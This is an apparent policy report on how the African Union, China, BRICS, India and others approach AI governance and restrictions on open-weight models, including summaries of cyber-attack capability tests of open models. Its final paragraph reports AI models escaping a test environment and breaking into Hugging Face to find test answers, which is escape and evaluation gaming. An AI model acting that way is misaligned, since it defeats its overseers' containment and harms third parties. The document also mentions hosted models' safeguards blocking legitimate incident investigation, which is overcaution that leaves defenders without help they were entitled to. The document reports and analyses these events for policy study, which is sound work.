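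It also asked the Commission to set up an expert advisory group to propose ways to govern AI, including its military uses. The group first met on 6 March 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). It has one expert from each of Africa's five regions, who work with AU departments, a UN technology office and a network of think tanks. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* gives the group a renewable four-year term and requires it to report every six months. The group's listed tasks range from early warning of conflicts to ethical advice on military AI, but don't include controls on the release of models.

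In April 2026, almost two years after requesting the common position, the Council was still asking the Commission to finish both it and the study. Until the common position exists, nobody can cite an agreed African view on AI and security when negotiating over restrictions.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), from that April meeting, is much more assertive about ownership. The Council wanted African sovereignty over "the entire AI ecosystem" and asked the Commission to speed up work on an African Fund for AI. It acknowledged the Addis Ababa dialogue and a start-up conference in Algiers, but didn't mention the Kigali declaration or its fund.

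The Council also backed industrial policies that support keeping data within a country, as well as "technology transfer and disclosure of source code to ensure digital catchup". This is the closest that an adopted AU text comes to a demand for open AI, but disclosure could mean publishing the code or only showing it to a regulator in confidence. Code is also of limited use without the model's weights, since a ministry that had only the code would have to train the model again. A company could therefore meet the demand as worded while keeping full control of its most capable model.

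Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April meeting as the start of a shift from early enthusiasm to a more realistic view of AI. They want the Council to examine autonomous weapons, drone warfare and biometric surveillance more closely, and they warn that separate AU initiatives may conflict. The new realism is clearest about dependence, while the Council's thinking on misuse is less developed.

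### The study of 99 documents

In *Strategic paradox*, a Cambridge study, Turobov (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. He found that the Union moved from grand claims about AI, for example that it might be humanity's last invention, to plans for sectors such as farming and health. He also found that the documents consistently addressed risks to journalists and press freedom, but only occasionally mentioned China, the United States or Europe. In his view, this reticence leaves African governments free to deal with all three.

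The paradox in his title concerns infrastructure. AU bodies openly acknowledge that about 590 million Africans lack electricity. They treat the shortage as a reason to announce ambitious plans, which they hope will attract money and create institutions. Turobov thinks this strategy is deliberate but could fail if the Union can't enforce or pay for what it announces.

Turobov doesn't explain how he chose or coded the documents in his article, and he quotes many of them by year without a title, so a reader can't tell how many support a given finding. He says most are general digital policies or communiqués that aren't binding. The documents also predate the Council's 2026 demands for source code and sovereignty.

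### Armed groups and proliferation

Several African governments are fighting armed groups, so an African security interest in restricting AI would probably show up first in what AU bodies say about those groups. The Council's 2024 communiqué didn't mention them. In March 2025, however, the chair of the AU Commission told the Council that misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors was "a phenomenon we are already witnessing" (Youssouf, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa*). He described faked videos used to recruit followers, spread extremist propaganda and impersonate politicians.

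He then suggested stronger regulation, better AI for counterterrorism, closer cooperation, more training and monitoring of AI's effects on society. None of these is aimed at keeping models away from armed groups, although "strong AI regulations" could include that. The African Union Peace and Security Council itself has responded similarly. In December 2025 it expressed concern about extremists who recruit through digital platforms and called for more collaboration, including on intelligence. In April 2026 it raised the "potential weaponization of AI" and, in the same paragraph, called for more electricity, computing power, data and expertise in Africa, treating misuse as a reason to give African states more AI.

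When the subject is weapons, AU bodies do argue for controls on proliferation the way governments usually do, by pointing to a dangerous capability that is spreading to armed groups and asking for a treaty. Turobov quotes a 2024 document in which the Union said that autonomous weapons "have been easily acquired by non-state actors", with disturbing consequences in Africa. The Union cited fighting in Libya and the Somali group al-Shabaab's use of drones to watch AU troops. Turobov also reports that it has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

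They haven't extended the argument to general-purpose models, and the harms they describe don't require such models. Amani Africa reports that an Islamic State affiliate has used armed drones, but a group can fly a drone with little or no AI, and making a convincing fake video doesn't require a frontier model. Withholding the next frontier model's weights would therefore do little to prevent these harms. A restriction could also hurt the governments concerned. A company that refused a model to every customer in Somalia would deny it to the government fighting al-Shabaab as well as to al-Shabaab.

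An African case for restricting frontier models would therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as an armed group using one to attack a power grid or develop a pathogen. AU bodies have not so far said that any model is too dangerous to publish, but their positions would allow them to make that case. They support binding limits on some weapons, prior review of large AI systems and a global compact.

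### African ownership and transfer from richer countries

The AU and the G77 share most of their African members, but the G77 mainly asks richer countries for technology transfer. AU texts put more emphasis on what Africans should own and build themselves, especially datasets in their own languages, data centres on the continent and companies that can keep their engineers. This is partly because the G77 addresses rich countries at the UN, while the AU wrote its strategy mostly for African governments.

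The two approaches also overlap. The Council included technology transfer in its 2026 communiqué, and the G77 has asked for "technological autonomy". Few African governments could pay for ownership on their own. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* puts Africa's infrastructure needs at $130 billion to $170 billion a year, against current investment of $80 billion. The institute argues that Africa risks regulating AI it doesn't own. It still favours African investment, because whoever owns the infrastructure could use it for political leverage.

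Ownership is unevenly spread within Africa too. At the Addis Ababa dialogue, the AU's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in early 2025. A ministry in Chad that rented time on an African-owned data centre in Nairobi would still depend on another country.

The AU's priorities give it a reason to want open weights, one the G77 has not emphasised. A clinic that uses a foreign company's hosted model usually has to send patients' questions abroad. If it runs a downloaded model on a local machine, the records can stay in the country and local engineers can fine-tune the model for the patients' language. That would serve the Council's aims on data and languages better than cheap access to a company's servers. But the clinic would still be using a system that a foreign developer had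 designed and trained, which is the kind of outside influence the ministers warned about in 2024.

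## China's offer of open models and the differences within BRICS

China is the only BRICS member whose companies publish models close to the frontier, so most of the open-source AI the group could share would come from China. Xi Jinping offered open models in two speeches in 2026. The other members want much of what he described, but they differ over how closely to tie themselves to China. Beijing may also restrict the most capable Chinese models.

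### AI as an international public good

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". He asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said no single country should develop AI alone. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, at the UN dialogue in Geneva earlier that month, China had presented its cheap open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality. The United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

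Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. Published weights fit this definition better than most things diplomats call public goods. Kenya can copy a model without taking anything from Peru, and the developer can't exclude either of them afterwards. Each extra copy costs almost nothing, so a country that has already paid to train a model can help a hundred others for little more than the revenue it gives up. Chips are different, because a chip being used for one country's work can't be used for another's at the same time.

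If sharing costs so little, a rule against it needs a good reason, and Xi thinks governments invoke security too easily. He called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and warned against "creating new historical injustice". He had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so the earlier injustice he had in mind was presumably that such technologies reached most developing countries late.

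This is a strong argument against broad controls, but it leaves room for narrow ones. Xi gave no test for telling an overstretched security concern from a sound one, so a government that withheld a model because it helped people make pathogens could say its concern was sound. He also wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control", and measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by five specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubted that China's leaders mean by it what AI safety researchers do. Even so, Xi raised the subject in front of the developing countries he was courting, while the G77 has not raised it in its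 statements on the new UN bodies.

The practical offers in Shanghai were modest. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or a thousand a year, which is seven or eight for each country in the G77. Xi told the BRICS summit in September that a broader Chinese development programme had trained over 200,000 people in the previous five years. China will also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, and work with six regional or international groups, including the African Union and BRICS, to develop centres for applying AI. Xi didn't promise chips or the weights of any particular model.

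### The proposal to BRICS

Xi was more specific about open source in his New Delhi speech on 13 September. According to the official English text, *Cementing the Foundation for BRICS Cooperation* (Xi, 2026), China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". It would also support cooperation on large language models, hold seminars and training courses, and "build an open ecosystem for AI".

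The word "zone" in most news reports comes from the Chinese text. According to Caixin's *习近平就推进“大金砖合作”提出人工智能开源普惠等五项倡议* (2026), Xi proposed a 人工智能开源专区. The last two characters mean a special zone or a dedicated section, and can refer to part of a website as well as a place. So the proposal could mean anything from a shared legal area with its own rules to a page that hosts models and discussion. Xi didn't say which models it would contain, under what licence, or who would pay for the compute.

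A zone for BRICS members is also hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download. Unless the zone restricts downloads to members, and so gives up openness, members gain from it only what comes with the models, such as training, translation or help with hardware.

The community was the first of five initiatives. Another was a "BRICS digital ecosystem cloud platform", which might supply some of the compute that downloaded models need. Members would then depend on whoever ran the platform. The other three covered trade and investment, smart factories and the training of engineers. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) reports that Xi had proposed a BRICS initiative on AI and "new industrialisation" the day before.

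BRICS leaders adopted neither proposal in their joint declaration, though they came fairly close to the one on AI in industry. According to webindia123, they noted that an existing BRICS centre for manufacturers already supports exchanges on new industrialisation, including through AI, in line with each member's priorities. On open source, they only reaffirmed their 2025 statement. AIthropology Lab's Hindi essay *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* ("Being open is not being shared", 2026) rightly says that China is proposing an architecture while BRICS has so far agreed only on a direction.

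China will have a better chance in 2027, when it chairs BRICS and hosts the summit, because the chair proposes the agenda and usually the first draft. *Xi Pitches Tech-Driven BRICS Agenda, Experts Question China’s Larger Vision* (Mathew, 2026) reports that experts want closer scrutiny of the initiatives and a clearer collective vision for the enlarged group.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

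China has also pursued AI cooperation outside BRICS. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 Shanghai conference, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in the city on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

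Eight more countries soon followed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania bring the total to 37 in the list accompanying *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese work on technical standards.

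Under the agreement, a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

- building AI skills and widening access to AI technologies and services
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, which includes "the joint building of open-source ecosystems"
- supporting the UN's role in governing AI

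SESEC describes no power for WAICO to inspect a company, license a model or order anyone to publish one. WAICO resembles a development agency more than a regulator. China could use it to spread open models, but a member could restrict a dangerous model at home without breaking any of the commitments SESEC describes.

A Chinese government-linked body estimated that the 37 members hold nearly half of the world's territory and people. UN figures put their share of the world's population closer to two fifths, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. Seven BRICS members have signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list, and neither is Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is unclear. Nigeria, Mexico and Bangladesh are also missing. *China's Xi Jinping calls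 for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list.

A country's absence from WAICO isn't necessarily a refusal. WAICO was still choosing its leaders when SESEC wrote, and some governments need months of legal review before joining. In New Delhi Xi invited the remaining BRICS members to join, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another of DigiChina's contributors, thinks the offer is more attractive than earlier Chinese attempts to found technology bodies, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and dislike following rules they didn't write. But she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes WAICO is making progress.

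### Kimi K3 and the APEC text

The Chinese company Moonshot gave Xi's argument a practical example by announcing its open-weight model Kimi K3 to coincide with the Shanghai conference. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America wrote for DigiChina that the announcement "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". At the conference, she found a rather bare Moonshot booth where visitors could win free credit for the company's models by following it on social media.

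DigiChina's editors thought the launch looked coordinated with the government's announcements. The timing suggests but doesn't prove this, since any AI company would want to launch a product that week. Either way, the public good that Xi offered belongs to a private company that has to earn money. Moonshot publishes its models' weights but also sells hosted access to the models, and it can stop publishing when that no longer suits it.

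A licence sets out what people may do with a model's weights. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, let anyone use, change and sell the model. Its only condition was that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. A health ministry could easily comply with these terms. But a licence covers only the model it comes with, and a company can choose stricter terms for each new one.

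The US government also promised to encourage open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. In July 2026 ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes China, Russia, Indonesia and the United States, endorsed a text on open models. APEC works by consensus and its statements aren't binding, so a text that both Washington and Beijing accepted probably requires little of either. But both governments support open models in general, which makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between a China that favours openness and a United States that opposes it. Both also have to decide what to do about the most dangerous models. India, Brazil and South Africa don't belong to APEC and had no say in the text.

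### Possible Chinese controls on weights

In July 2026 the press reported that China might restrict foreign access to some of its own open models. Writing in DigiChina, Arcesati described this as an "emerging discussion on AI export controls" and couldn't tell whether officials feared unsafe AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. During the BRICS summit in September, official commentary indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. These are signs of a debate in Beijing that could continue for a long time without producing a rule. Xi mentioned no such controls in Shanghai or in his speech on 13 September.

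China wouldn't need a new legal system to control the spread of its open models. It already keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies to it, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses.

Schaefer said Chinese companies may publish less, whatever the government does about exports, because each new frontier model costs more to train and the risks of release increase as models improve. The rising cost will tempt companies to sell access to their best models instead of giving them away. She read Xi's speech as a sign that China wasn't ready to abandon open source, partly because free models encourage other countries to depend on Chinese technology. But she expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

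The effect on China's argument would depend on the kind of rule. If Beijing required companies to test every model before release and to withhold, both at home and abroad, any that gave serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, Xi could defend the rule with his own statements on malicious use and human control. He would also be accepting the main point of those who want restrictions, that a government may judge some models too dangerous to publish.

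China would find an export control harder to defend. Publishing weights online exports them to everyone, so the only way to keep a model from foreigners is not to publish it. Chinese companies could still use the model through servers in China, while companies in Jakarta or São Paulo waited for permission. China would be putting its own security ahead of other countries' access, which is what Xi accused others of doing. WAICO's aims include a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", and its members could reasonably ask how an export control fits that aim.

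Under either rule, an Indonesian university could keep its copy of Kimi K3, but it could no longer count on Chinese developers to keep publishing models near the frontier. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina that Beijing took the safety of Chinese models less seriously while they lagged behind American ones, and has paid it more attention as they catch up. If she is right, China may have been enthusiastic about openness partly because it was behind, and its interests could move closer to those of the United States as the gap narrows.

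### India

India set out its own approach five months before the Shanghai conference, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. Participants adopted a declaration with seven headings, called "chakras", which include trustworthy AI, AI in science and "democratizing AI resources" (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration and that it emphasises national sovereignty.

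Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes India's aim at the summit as a path between Washington and Beijing. India had some success with this within BRICS. The AI passage in September's BRICS declaration, as webindia123 summarises it, covers access to AI resources, trustworthy technologies, AI science, energy efficiency, and economic growth and social good. Those are five of India's seven headings, two of them in nearly the same words. The BRICS position on AI in 2026 was therefore closer to India's framework than to China's, probably because India chaired the talks, as China will next year.

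India has little reason to want China in charge. The two countries dispute their border, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly clash there in 2020. But India is open to Chinese models that it can run itself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, India's technology minister said the government would host it on Indian servers. India could therefore benefit from China's open models without joining WAICO or the BRICS zone.

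In New Delhi both leaders complained about restrictions, though they seem to have had different ones in mind. Xi rejected the strategy of "small yard, high fences", a phrase American officials use for strict controls on a few technologies. AIthropology Lab reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, warned against using technology and critical minerals as weapons. His warning applied to China at least as much as to the United States, because China dominates the processing of many such minerals and its export controls on rare-earth magnets disrupted Indian carmakers in 2025.

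In February 2026, the week of its AI summit, India also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement in which partner countries coordinate supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. Deng (2026), in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, published by China's state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who see common interests in open-source technology but think China and India need more political trust before they can act on them.

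### Brazil, the Emirates and the sanctioned members

Brazil is friendlier to China's offer. It hosted the July 2025 summit at which BRICS leaders called for open-source AI and UN-led governance (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said there that new technologies need a governance model that is "fair, inclusive, and equitable" (quoted by D'Auria in an article for Brazil's BRICS presidency). A year later Brazil became a founding member of WAICO.

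Brazil supports both open source and regulation. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would put stricter duties on riskier AI systems, and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks. It could accept a limit on dangerous models, more easily if the limit were agreed through the UN than if the US or China decided it alone.

An exemption from technology controls is more useful to the United Arab Emirates than general condemnation of them, because it is building very large data centres and wants American chips to fill them. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026 and isn't on WAICO's list. The United States relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with fellow BRICS member Iran, according to a headline published with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation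 Organization*.

Russia and Iran can't expect an exemption from controls on open models. Both face heavy sanctions, and the leading American AI companies don't offer their services in either country. Open Chinese models are among the best they can get, so they have a stronger interest in continued publication than almost any other BRICS member. They would also be among the first countries American officials worried about when considering who might download a frontier model.

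### One "Global South" position

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". The term loosely means developing countries, which do share some demands. The G77, BRICS and the African Union all ask for more skills, infrastructure and money, and for a larger part in writing the rules. India and China can agree on these points, which is why texts about capacity-building pass by consensus.

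Support for China's own plan is much narrower. WAICO's 37 members equal little more than a quarter of the G77's membership, and Russia and several others are not in the G77. Thirteen of the African Union's 55 members have joined WAICO. Johanna Costigan, also writing in DigiChina, thinks offers of protection from exclusion are persuasive in countries without frontier AI companies. She adds that China finds it harder to pass as a developing country as its economic power grows. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was similarly careful, saying that China "portrays itself" as speaking for countries left behind.

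The members also do not divide neatly into those that worry about dangerous AI and those that want everything published. Of six G77 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya went on to found WAICO, while India, Nigeria and Rwanda have not joined so far. China, which leads WAICO, also signed the declaration. Joining WAICO is better evidence of a government's diplomacy than of how much risk it would accept from an open model.

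A government that wanted to restrict a frontier model would therefore face different objections from India, the United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia, and no single concession would satisfy all three. India would ask whether it had a say in the decision, and the Emirates would ask whether the rule affected their supply of chips. Ethiopia, which can afford neither large data centres nor expensive subscriptions, would have more reason to ask what it could use instead and at what price.

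## The case for restricting the release of the most capable models

People who want to hold back some AI models mostly argue that a few models give real help to someone planning a computer attack or making a pathogen. They add that once a developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can recall them or enforce safeguards on them, and that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. They conclude that developers should keep the weights of the most dangerous models private, or at least wait before publishing them.

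This argument applies only to open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, since a model that translates Swahili or spots crop disease is of little use to an attacker. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 company post that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", much the same phrase Xi had used ten days earlier. The disagreement is about the few most capable models at any time, and about who decides which of them are dangerous.

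### Evidence on computer attacks

The best public evidence concerns computer attacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

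AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suited a novice with some technical background, and the hardest suited an expert with ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model that Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. V4-Pro did worse, but a full run with it cost about $1.19, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models.

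Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeated the network attack with Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in, and K3's safeguards did not prevent this.

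K3 did much worse on a test using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same help from them.

By October, open-weight models could do damage outside a test network. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Skilled attackers have long studied fixes to find the flaws behind them, but now the work is cheap and anyone can download a model that does it.

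### Evidence on biology

There is less public evidence on biological weapons. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry questions, and at advising on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. It estimated that open models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones, so open-weight models have probably reached a similar level since. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

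Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and laboratory practice as well as the ability to answer questions. A model that is useful to a trained biologist may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Amodei worries that a capable enough model would let people use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well. He presents this as a concern that tests should settle, not as a finding. The biological case for restriction therefore relies more on how much harm one successful attack would do than on any demonstrated attack, and people will disagree about how much inconvenience that justifies.

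### What publication makes irreversible

As AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Even the technology companies that campaign against restrictions accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

The US government's attempt to contain encryption software in the 1990s supports this part of the argument. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for private email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters later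 exported the code as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

US export controls on encryption had more effect on commercial products. American firms gave foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke it in about eight days. The rules left ordinary users outside the United States less secure without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. Developing countries have reason to fear the same result from careless AI controls.

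The comparison with encryption is imperfect in two ways. First, small groups in many countries could write software as good as PGP, which ran on any home computer, but few organisations can train a frontier model. A government therefore has more power over AI before publication than it had over encryption. It also has some power after publication, through the chips that large models need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control, but only at the right chokepoints. Second, encryption is mainly a means of protection, so the fact that the world survived its spread is little evidence that tools for attack can spread safely.

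American courts also complicated the controls. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

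### How much time a restriction buys

If a dangerous model can't be recalled, the case for delaying its release depends on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable one. Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 | Computer attacks | 6 to 10 months |
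| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Computer attacks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

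Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many tests into one score. Because the organisations use different tests, the table can't show whether the lag grew between July and October. AISI's two figures are easier to compare and show that the gap has narrowed since 2025. But AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

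Suppose a company releases a model in January that can break into hospital computers, but keeps its weights private. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model in June, the first company will have delayed attackers' access to such a model by five months. Keeping its weights private after June will not delay them further.

To gain more time, a restriction would have to bind whoever publishes the next model. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law against publication would do little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a similar point about slowing AI development as a whole. He thinks making advanced AI safe requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. Amodei also says safety testing would have to include China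 to be effective, and thinks China might agree because a biological attack would hurt it too.

Amodei would lengthen the lag by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping companies from using the outputs of American models at industrial scale to train their own. If that worked, it would also slow the improvement of the open models that developing countries use.

The months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones are useful only if defenders have access to the closed models in that time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have that access. A company that withholds a model from everyone keeps it from attackers but gives defenders no such head start.

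Six months is long enough to find and fix many flaws in widely used software, but not to replace a hospital's old computers, and it is much too short for the multi-year biological defence that Amodei describes. A short delay therefore makes most sense for a model that is dangerous mainly because of its hacking skills. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the same reasoning supports withholding the weights until a defence exists. Withholding them would require an agreement among all the capable developers.

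### From vetted access to a ban

The mildest restriction is staged access, in which a developer first offers a model to vetted users, such as firms that protect important software, and widens access later. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way. AISI's argument about preparation time fits staged access well, and the developer could still publish the weights once defenders had caught up. The difficulty is choosing the vetted users, since a developer in California is more likely to know an American bank than the electricity company in Lusaka.

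A capability threshold applies only to models that tests show can do something specific and dangerous. Amodei supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from, and would use the results to judge whether open models pose a greater risk. He cites industry proposals that exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic's proposals would in practice ban everything that makes open models good. China might be able to accept a threshold, although Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

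In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that its filters for catching misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The pause concerns models that Anthropic runs on its own servers, but the reasoning applies more strongly to published weights, because nobody can enforce a filter on them. The pause is voluntary and doesn't stop competitors from releasing similar models.

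Under licensing, developers would need a government's permission to release a model. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An open-weight release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the weights, so a government could only block it beforehand.

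David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. His point about China is a stronger objection to a rule for all models than to a rule for only the few that fail a test. He also assumes that Beijing would publish models that are dangerous to China too.

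A ban on publication could cover only dangerous models or all models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Support for banning all open models is harder to find. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

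Vetted access and licences pose a risk to developing countries that a ban on publication doesn't, because whoever grants them could favour some countries over others.

### Added risk over existing tools

Critics of restrictions say their supporters must show how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, hosted models and existing open models, not just that someone could misuse it. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton made this argument in 2023, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* calls their paper the backbone of the policy debate. They found limited evidence of added danger and preferred capability thresholds to blanket restrictions. A US government agency reached a compatible conclusion in 2024, when it recommended monitoring the evidence before restricting anything.

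This is the right comparison, but the answer in 2023 was about much weaker models. In the 2026 tests, open models did things that a search engine can't, such as carrying out most of an attack without a human expert. The tests also show that each new model adds something, since K3 could finish a network attack in which GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11.

By the same comparison, withholding another model as capable as GLM-5.3 would protect nobody, because anyone who wants GLM-5.3 can already get it. The threshold in a sensible rule would have to rise as published models improve, and the rule's supporters would have to accept that some models they once thought too dangerous to publish no longer need restricting.

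### Models that defenders can run themselves

In July 2026 attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, using an AI agent that carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. The company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. They first tried leading hosted models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

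Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal evaluation. ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills, and that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

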